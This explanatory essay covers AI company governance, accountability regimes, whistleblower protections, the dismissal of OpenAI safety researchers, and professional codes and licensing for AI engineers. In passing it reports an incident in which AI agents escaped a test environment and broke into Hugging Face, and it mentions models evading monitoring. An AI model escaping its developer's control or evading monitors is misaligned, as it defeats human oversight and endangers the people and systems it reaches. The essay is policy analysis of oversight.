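The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, as it did before the company listed its shares in November 2026. Before the listing, ordinary stockholders elected two of the others and investors with preferred shares elected one. Stockholders now elect those three in a general vote, which the founders control through another special share, Class F. That share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic sells to others.

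People who bought shares in Anthropic's listing got a financial stake but very little say. The prospectus warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, both in a class of shares with no general vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

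If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders' share lapses once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. After that, directors serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The trust's share does not expire.

Employees may get a vote on one of the trust's four directors. If the trustees want to appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report relaying TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

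Suppose the trustees decide that the chief executive is reckless and try to replace all four of their directors with people who will dismiss him. The committee objects to removing the special director, and the employees vote to keep that person. The trustees now have three reliable votes out of seven. If the three directors elected by the founders support the chief executive, the director whom the employees kept has the deciding vote. Anthropic's employees would therefore have a formal vote that could settle the outcome, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get the outcome they wanted.

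Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, both outside investors and the trust have lost influence over Anthropic's safety decisions to people who work at the company. Whether that is good for safety depends on those people, who understand the models better than most investors do but also own a great deal of stock.

Investors and suppliers can still exert financial pressure. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Some suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent, though there is no sign that any has used them to influence the company. A long halt would cut income while those payments remained due. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly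 question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. The six-week training delay announced eleven days after the listing does not settle that question, because Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion.

### Naming the manager who answers

A board can make a bad decision as a group and leave no one person to blame. Britain has tried to prevent this in finance with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It grew out of the 2008 banking crisis, after which a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority enforce it. The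 FCA oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority oversees whether banks and insurers are financially sound.

A regulator must approve each senior manager before that person starts work. The firm submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager answers for. If the firm then breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in the post. The regulator has to prove this failure, because in 2016 Parliament dropped its plan to make managers prove their innocence.

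The penalties include fines, public censure and a ban from the industry. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years. Below senior level, the firm itself must certify every year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

The official evaluations are favourable but based on weak evidence. In a survey for the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of firms said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But the survey recorded opinions rather than misconduct, and firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The FCA's 2019 review of banks found that senior managers were clearer about what they were accountable for, but that many firms struggled to explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

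The two regulators penalised senior managers in only a handful of public cases in the first decade. The first was in 2018, when they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. There may be so few cases because managers behave better for fear of punishment, or because cases are hard to prove.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. TSB had moved its customers to the system, which was run by a sister company, in April 2018, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The sister company had assured TSB that it was ready, and the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to establish whether this was true. A bank that relies on a developer's claims about an AI model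 is in much the same position.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on who should answer for harm caused by AI and how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on it. The FCA has held that it does not need special rules for AI because existing ones, including this regime, already apply. Also in January, it began a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance in the longer term.

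Both positions have some merit. A bank's operations chief is already accountable for its technology, but may not know what counts as reasonable steps when even the developer can't fully explain a model's answers.

### Would it work for AI developers?

Copying the regime would require each frontier developer to name one executive responsible for testing dangerous capabilities, one for protecting the model's weights, one for releases, and one for the company's own use of its models. In the earlier email assistant example, an executive who approved the launch despite the 12% failure rate found by the risk team would have to justify that decision to a regulator with the power to impose a ban. This would give the executive a personal reason to listen to the risk team, which neither a safety framework nor public benefit status provides.

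The rules that hold bank executives personally accountable would need several changes before they could be applied to AI developers. A senior manager's duty to take reasonable steps applies when the firm has broken a rule, and financial firms are subject to many rules. If the law does not specify what a developer must do about, for example, a model that helps with cyberattacks, naming a responsible executive adds little.

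Fines would also need to be far larger, or be replaced by bans. Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. Even after they give away the 80% they have pledged, a fine the size of Staley's would be trivial to them, whereas a ban from running an AI company would still matter.

Slow enforcement is harder to fix. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure. A developer that released a major model about every 110 days would release about 16 in that time. A regulator would need powers to suspend an executive or a release while it investigated.

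The most common objection is that personal liability leads to defensive paperwork. Managers who fear an investigation keep records to protect themselves, ask lawyers to approve routine decisions, and spend time on files instead of on the risk. The objection has some merit. In 2025 the British government set out to halve the regime's burden on firms, which suggests that some of the paperwork wasn't useful. AI developers could easily start producing defensive paperwork too, since writing a long safety report is much easier than making a model safe.

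Supporters can reply that some of the paperwork is necessary, because the problem of many hands returns when nobody records who approved a release and on what evidence. The regulator fined Abarca even though he had the supplier's written assurance, which also suggests that a file is a poor defence if nobody tested what was in it. Such fines would discourage box-ticking at an AI developer only if the regulator had staff who could rerun a safety test and judge whether it was any good.

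## Employees who object and the protection of whistleblowers

An employee is often the first to learn that a developer has skipped a safety test or broken a promise, because outsiders see mostly what the company publishes. A regulator has little reason to rerun a test unless somebody warns it that the first result was wrong.

Outsiders may see little of what happens in an AI company's safety incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed its most serious security incident, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, examine internal records. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited press reports that the company had dictated the terms of this audit and supplied data from only one week of the operation.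 Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An employee who had seen the records from the other weeks could correct the company's account, but might lose their job for doing so.

### From the manager to the press

Suppose an engineer finds that a large developer has released a model without running a test that its published safety framework requires. The obvious person to tell is the engineer's manager, who may be able to order the test quickly. But the manager may have skipped the test to meet a launch date, and probably also decides the engineer's pay rises.

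An internal hotline lets employees report a concern without going through their manager. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to run one that accepts anonymous reports. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the company must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that companies can probably work out who made a report, and that the law does not explicitly bar them from trying. If only four people knew about the missing test, the company could soon identify the engineer, even from an anonymous report.

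The engineer could also write directly to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent its board a memo about weak security after a major incident. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he recalls getting "an official HR warning" for it. OpenAI later dismissed him but denied that the security concerns were the reason. Such a warning discourages other employees from writing to the board.

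A regulator has legal powers that a hotline lacks. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). But LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no violation of the law, and that SB 53 does not require the office to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The engineer in the example would be in a fairly strong position, because a large developer that ignores its own published framework breaks California law.

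Employees can reach the widest audience through the press, but talking to it carries the most legal risk. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to share inside information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, even using only public facts. SB 53 overrides contracts that would stop covered safety staff from making the reports it protects, but LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

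### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. It said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

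In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked advanced AI companies to agree to four things:

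- Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that staff had earned.
- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

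The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because a document explaining how a model evades monitoring might alert the public but might also help someone misuse the model. The signatories partly answered this objection by treating publication as a last resort, but they did not say who would decide whether the other routes had failed. Platformer complained that they gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Their letter is therefore weak evidence about any particular danger, although people bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly have given many details.

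### What the law protects

Several laws now offer some of what the signatories wanted. The last row of the table is only a bill.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Damages; a fine on the employer of up to $10,000 |
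| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Damages, legal fees, and a court order against the retaliation |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The organisation or a public authority; in some cases the public | Compensation and other relief under national law |
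| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI companies' employees; a later version adds contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The company or the government | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

SB 53 introduces protection in California for some warnings about dangers that are still legal, but it sets a high threshold. The employee must reasonably believe there is a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Hardly anyone can estimate the damage from a new kind of AI failure precisely enough to know whether it meets this threshold, so cautious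 employees may keep quiet.

It is also unclear which employees SB 53 covers. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but a court could read the definition more narrowly. Contractors do not qualify, although developers often use them to test models. The California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill's sponsor could not later recall key details of the last-minute amendments. The law applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have done so.

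The $10,000 fine is unlikely to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Kokotajlo alone had almost 200 times as much at stake. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, but retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

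California eases that problem by shifting the burden of proof. An employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for a legitimate reason.

The European rules have a similar shift and cover more people. Since August 2026 they have protected anyone who reports a suspected breach of the AI Act in a work-related context. Such a person can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. A European employee still has to connect the danger to a breach of the law, which is easier for the most capable general models because the AI Act obliges their developers to assess and reduce serious risks.

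Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by late August. The proposed standard, a "substantial and specific" danger, sets no minimum number of deaths, and US law has used it to protect federal employees for decades. Even so, both versions faced uncertain prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

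### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, each researcher had broken the rules more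 than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

The three former employees said OpenAI had given them different reasons for their firing. Korbak said the company told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his post: "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni recalled being told in an exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied this, and the group wrote in its letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing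 material. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff did not remove it when she asked.

In a letter published on 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns to a news site about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that their dismissals would frighten colleagues into silence and give OpenAI an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators.

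Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about information while doing useful safety work. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, and publishing the details of a violation might expose more sensitive material. But it could have privately given each person a specific written reason, and Korbak says he got nothing in writing.

Existing law probably would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR. Korbak and Balesni investigated agents that had escaped their developer's control, so SB 53 very likely covered them as employees, provided that California law governed their contracts. It is less certain that it covered Wang. But SB 53 protects reports only to officials and to certain people inside the company. METR is a private non-profit, so reports to it are not protected, even though OpenAI had invited it in. California's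 general whistleblower law does not protect them either, because METR is not a public body. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for a way to report to an independent organisation, but California lawmakers left it out.

The three might still have a claim if they had raised the same concerns with a superior. If Balesni, for example, had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, and could show that this contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. A court could order it to produce the evidence. The public accounts do not establish whether any of the three made such a report. Their joint letter can't count as one, because they published it after losing their jobs.

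The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised would learn a great deal from conversations with staff, who will say less if they have to guess which details could get them dismissed. A company could solve much of this problem by writing down in advance what staff may share, and lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of people employees can safely report to.

### What happens to people who object

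Research on other software companies suggests that spotting a problem is often easier than getting it fixed. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software on five continents. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because of their own insecurity and their employers' incentives. Because participants described their own experiences, the study can explain why objections fail but cannot measure how often they do.

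*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the named employees who blew the whistle, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Rewards also seemed to encourage whistleblowing. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in industries without such rewards. SB 53 offers no reward, and one might not work as well for AI, because a warning that prevents a disaster leaves no recovered money to share with the whistleblower.

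Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need collective power, and employees at AI companies have sometimes used it, as when OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return in 2023. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were also much safer than a lone signatory would have been. But a statement that so many people can sign will be general, and reporting something specific, such as a skipped test, usually falls to the few people who know about it.

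### Refusing an instruction

Supporters of professional standards sometimes argue that a professional duty would protect an employee who refuses to do something dangerous. California law already protects employees in any profession who refuse to take part in breaking the law. A professional duty would therefore matter most when an instruction is dangerous but legal.

American courts have given professional duties limited weight. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), Grace Pierce, a physician, objected to developing a children's medicine that contained a large amount of saccharin, then a suspected cause of cancer. After the company took her off the project, she resigned and sued. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a code of ethics could sometimes support a claim for wrongful dismissal. It ruled against Pierce because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research and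 the company could not have tested the drug on people without the government's permission.

In *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), the accountant Diane Mariani said that her employer, a health insurer, had dismissed her for objecting to misleading accounts. Colorado's Supreme Court held that the state accountancy board's rules of conduct could support her claim because they had the force of law and served the public, not just accountants.

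Most AI engineers have no such board, though licensing could create one. An engineer who refused to release the email assistant with a 12% failure rate could cite a voluntary code, but a general duty to avoid harm would probably give no more protection than Pierce's oath did. A rule against releasing a system that had failed a specified safety test would be much clearer for a court to enforce.

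## Codes of ethics for computing professionals

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and practitioners, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and last updated it in 2018. BCS has a code of conduct too. Each code binds only people who choose to join the society. Either society can expel a member who breaks its code, but neither can take away that person's job.

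### What members have to do

ACM tells its members to put the public good first, work only in areas where they are competent, and build secure systems. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*, an article on Linux.com, notes that the code also calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing them or not deploy the system. Few professional codes come this close to recommending a pause, but a developer that tests each new version can say it is already reassessing the risks.

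BCS (2022) sets out its members' duties to the public interest, to competence and integrity, to the employer or client, and to the profession. Members must have "due regard" for public health, privacy and security. They may not misrepresent a product's performance, or withhold information about it unless they have a legal duty of confidentiality.

In the earlier email assistant example, a product manager who belonged to BCS would break this rule by telling customers that the filter stopped 98% of attacks after the risk team had found a 12% failure rate. An engineer who thought the launch was unsafe would have a much weaker duty. When instructions conflict with a member's professional judgment, BCS expects the member to "indicate the likely risks and consequences". An engineer who did that could still help with the launch and would probably comply with the code.

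Taking the test results to an outside safety organisation could break the BCS code, because members need their employer's permission to disclose confidential information unless the law requires it. Yet BCS expects members to support colleagues who blow the whistle in good faith. ACM goes further and accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders ignore a danger.

BCS says that its code governs the individual and "not the nature of the business". *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) defends a similar division, arguing that whether a company should develop a tool at all is often a matter of business ethics, outside the developer's control. The debate over pausing AI development is about whether to build more capable models, so an engineer's code does not govern the central decision in that debate.

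### Complaints and expulsions

ACM's procedures in 2022 normally required a complaint to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee could reject the complaint or start an inquiry, which ACM aimed to finish within six months. Penalties included a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences, and expulsion. ACM could decline a complaint if another organisation had a more substantial interest in it or if legal action was already under way. Either could easily be true of a complaint about an unsafe release at an AI company.

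BCS requires members to report each other's breaches immediately and accepts complaints from outsiders. Under the *Bye-laws of the British Computer Society* (2014), an accused member gets at least 21 days' notice of a hearing and can bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses.

| | ACM | BCS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the code binds | Members of ACM and its special interest groups | All members, whatever their grade, role or country |
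| Who decides a contested case | The governing council, by a three-quarters vote, or two of three panel members | The trustees, by a two-thirds vote of those present, or an authorised committee |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion | Expulsion |

ACM receives only 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code, according to an article in its magazine, Communications of the ACM, published before a 2023 consultation. Only 2 to 5 of these are within scope and have enough evidence to investigate. ACM also receives about 100 complaints a year about its publications, on matters such as plagiarism. These figures do not show how many cases end in expulsion. ACM keeps most proceedings confidential, and a law firm warned it that a proposal to disclose more would carry a "significant" risk of defamation claims. BCS does not seem to publish comparable figures.

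Ethical problems are probably far more common than complaints about them. About 19% of IT professionals faced an ethical challenge at work in 2023, according to a BCS report covered by UKAuthority, a British public-sector technology news site. At that rate, nearly 13,000 of BCS's 67,000 members would have faced one. If only one in a hundred of those challenges involved a breach by another member, there would be over 120 cases to report, many more than ACM receives. But the survey figure does not show how serious the challenges were, and many may have come from employers, whom neither society can discipline.

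The Post Office scandal tested BCS's powers. The Post Office had used data from faulty accounting software called Horizon to bring fraud prosecutions against many of the people who ran its local branches. Gareth Jenkins, who helped build Horizon, defended it in court as an expert witness, according to the BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry*. In his evidence, he cited his BCS membership and two chartered titles. Engprax (2024), a software audit firm that had pressed BCS to act, says Jenkins gave up his credentials after being warned he could face disciplinary action. It knows of nobody else in the scandal who lost professional status under such a threat.

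BCS's bye-laws delay a member's resignation until any investigation already under way has ended. A member who resigns before an investigation begins avoids a finding, and the public never learns whether the member broke the code.

### Testing the ACM code

A rarely enforced code could still be useful if reading it led people to make better decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told 29 of the students and 49 of the professionals that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. This group saw a short version of the code, with a link to the full text. The researchers told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards.

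Participants then responded to 11 scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. In one, the developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to detect official tests and pollute less during them. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

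The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for either students or professionals. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). The overall result held when the researchers excluded two students who had barely looked at the code.

This is reasonable evidence that a quick look at the code does not greatly change people's decisions, but it can't rule out a modest effect. With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a fall in willingness to cheat from 40% to 30%. The comparison group had also received an ethical reminder, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. And the choices were hypothetical. A real developer could ask a colleague for advice or propose a third option, and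 might act differently under pressure from a manager.

Participants also saw the code only once, and briefly, so an employer that trained its staff in the code for years and disciplined those who broke it might get a different result. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with software developers.

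News stories may work better than rules. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest teaching developers about such cases. But the comparison was not randomised, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway.

Later research has mostly examined how developers handle ethics at work, without testing a code directly. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), around 30% of the practitioners surveyed said they never worked with experts in fields such as ethics or law on AI projects, and about 4% said they always did. Most said that their personal values strongly influenced their work. Such developers may rely more on their own values than on any professional standard when deciding what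 "extraordinary care" means.

Some developers now write ethical expectations into the instruction files for coding agents, AI systems that write software. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) found that these statements focused more on developers than on end users or society. The duty to the public in ACM's code may therefore have little influence on agent-written software unless a person includes it in the instructions or checks the software against it.

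### Why medical ethics is hard to copy

Many organisations have published principles for AI that resemble those of medicine, such as avoiding harm. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that these principles work for doctors because of four things that AI development lacks:

- Doctors share the aim of helping patients and owe them fiduciary duties, which are obligations to put the patient's interests first.
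- Their profession has a long history of developing norms of good conduct.
- They have proven methods for turning principles into practice.
- Legal and professional bodies can hold them accountable.

A clinician who wants to avoid harming a child can look up the maximum dose, and knows that a licensing body may investigate a mistake. An engineer building the hospital's dosing assistant may want to avoid harm just as much, but has no settled rule on how often the software may misread a patient's weight. The engineer also works for a company that wants to sell the product, and owes the child no fiduciary duty.

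Interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues, summarised in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), provide some evidence of the third gap. The paper concludes that developers still lack tools for applying ethical principles in their work, and that some software companies disregard professional ethics altogether.

One reply is that every profession starts out this way. Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, told a conference in September 2026 that professional structures emerge because "society learns, sometimes painfully" what happens without them (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). On this view, AI developers can develop norms and methods as they gain experience, and legislators can supply the accountability. Legislators have already begun to hold companies accountable through the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

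Time alone won't give developers and users the same aims, however. Accountancy is a better precedent for this problem than medicine, because a company's accountant, like a developer, works for an employer whose interests may conflict with the public's. The Mariani case suggests that an enforceable duty to the public could partly make up for the lack of shared aims. But the accountancy rules in that case had the force of law, which supports Mittelstadt's main point that principles are not enough by themselves.

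### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when an organisation publishes ethical principles to look responsible, and often to discourage regulation, without changing what it does. Wood and Rimmer, whose work McNamara and colleagues cite, think codes became popular partly because they help organisations appear ethical, but they also consider a code a useful starting point.

The charge is plausible because a code can win people's trust whether or not it improves conduct. In a YouGov survey commissioned by BCS, 75% of over 2,000 British adults said they would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register and accountable to a code. The respondents probably assumed that somebody enforces the code. Jenkins's credentials could also have made his evidence more persuasive in court, though his BCS membership did not guarantee that the software worked.

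A company's own code is even more open to suspicion than a professional society's, because the company writes it, interprets it and decides whether to penalise its own breaches. The practitioners Malone-Gawu interviewed said that individual companies or teams each set their own definitions of fairness, and several wanted common standards from outside.

Defenders of codes reply that even an insincere promise lets other people hold the organisation to it. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a code helps employees think about a dilemma before it arises and gives them a reason to refuse. An engineer who objects to a launch is in a better position if they can point to a written rule against misrepresenting test results than if they can only say that the launch feels wrong.

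Courts can use a code if it is specific enough. BCS's rule against misrepresenting performance is more useful to them than its requirement of "due regard" for public health, because a judge can compare what a company told customers with what its tests found. A code could also serve as evidence of the standard of care in a negligence case, but experts would still have to explain how much testing "extraordinary care" requires.

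Codes of ethics don't help if employees are afraid to object. According to an Engprax poll of 280 British software engineers, 75% faced retaliation the last time they reported wrongdoing. That figure may be based on fewer than 280 people, since not every engineer has reported something, but it suggests that a written rule offers limited protection.

### A code without a penalty

In 2024 BCS's president, Alastair Revell, said that even after disciplining a member "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them", according to UKAuthority. Many AI employers may never have asked for BCS membership, so the threat of expulsion is unlikely to stop someone with a large financial interest in a launch.

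A code can still help people who want to act well but are unsure how. There seem to be many such people, since four in five BCS members told the society in 2026 that they wanted recognised ethical training or certification. A code can also help colleagues object together, because they can cite the same rule instead of each arguing from their own conscience. But it does little to stop a manager who understands the rule and gains by ignoring it.

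Employers and customers can impose a penalty that a professional society cannot. A company could write the ACM code into its engineers' contracts and dismiss those who break it. BCS wants everyone in a technology role in the British public sector, including those working for contractors, to be required to register and follow a code of conduct. An engineer who was expelled could then lose a government job, but could still train models for a private developer.

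## Licensing AI engineers

A professional society can expel an engineer, but it can't stop a private developer from employing that person to train models. A licensing requirement could, because nobody could legally do the work without a licence. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes requiring a federal licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products in the United States.

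Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for tasks such as diagnosing patients, at least one of them within four weeks. Sharma cites a review that found none of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course fit for clinical use. Hospitals were already using such tools. Sharma thinks engineers would have hesitated to sell them if they could have lost their livelihood over basic errors in training and testing.

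### From a degree to a disciplinary hearing

The plan starts with education. Leading universities already teach broadly similar AI courses, but very few AI degrees require students to study safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make those subjects compulsory.

Congress would then create a licensing board to assess applicants. American states license most professions, but Sharma prefers a federal board because AI products cross state lines, and points out that the federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators. The board would include members of the public, and Sharma suggests that half its members be people who do not practise AI engineering.

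The board's first task would be to define AI engineering. Sharma is sure it includes training a model, but would let the board decide whether it includes collecting the data or testing the result. Academic research and open-source work would be exempt because, Sharma reasons, the people doing it are not building systems for the public, just as a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

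Next, the board and professional associations would write binding standards. Sharma would model them on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, reviewing research, drafting criteria, testing them in practice and taking public comments. Sharma calls existing AI standards, including the ACM code, "threadbare" by comparison.

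Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. A tribunal could then fine the engineer, order more training, or suspend or revoke the licence. To stop engineers from going easy on each other, Sharma suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

Finally, people harmed by a product could sue its engineers for malpractice. Sharma expects employers to insure their engineers against these suits, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a financial reason not to put engineers in risky situations.

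### Who signs for the whole system

Sharma's best answer to the problem of many hands comes from civil engineering. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the person in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own work. The American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, and held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers.

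An AI developer could have a similar rule. One licensed engineer would give final approval to the email assistant from the earlier example and be accountable for everything from its training data to its 12% failure rate. That engineer would have a strong reason to ask who wrote the attacks in the first test.

The signing engineer could also refuse to sign. The Pierce and Mariani cases showed that an American court is more likely to protect an employee who relies on a specific rule with the force of law than one who relies on a general oath. A licensing board could write such rules, and could also require engineers to share serious safety findings outside their company. A rule that named approved evaluators might have helped the OpenAI researcher who said he lost his job over how he communicated with METR.

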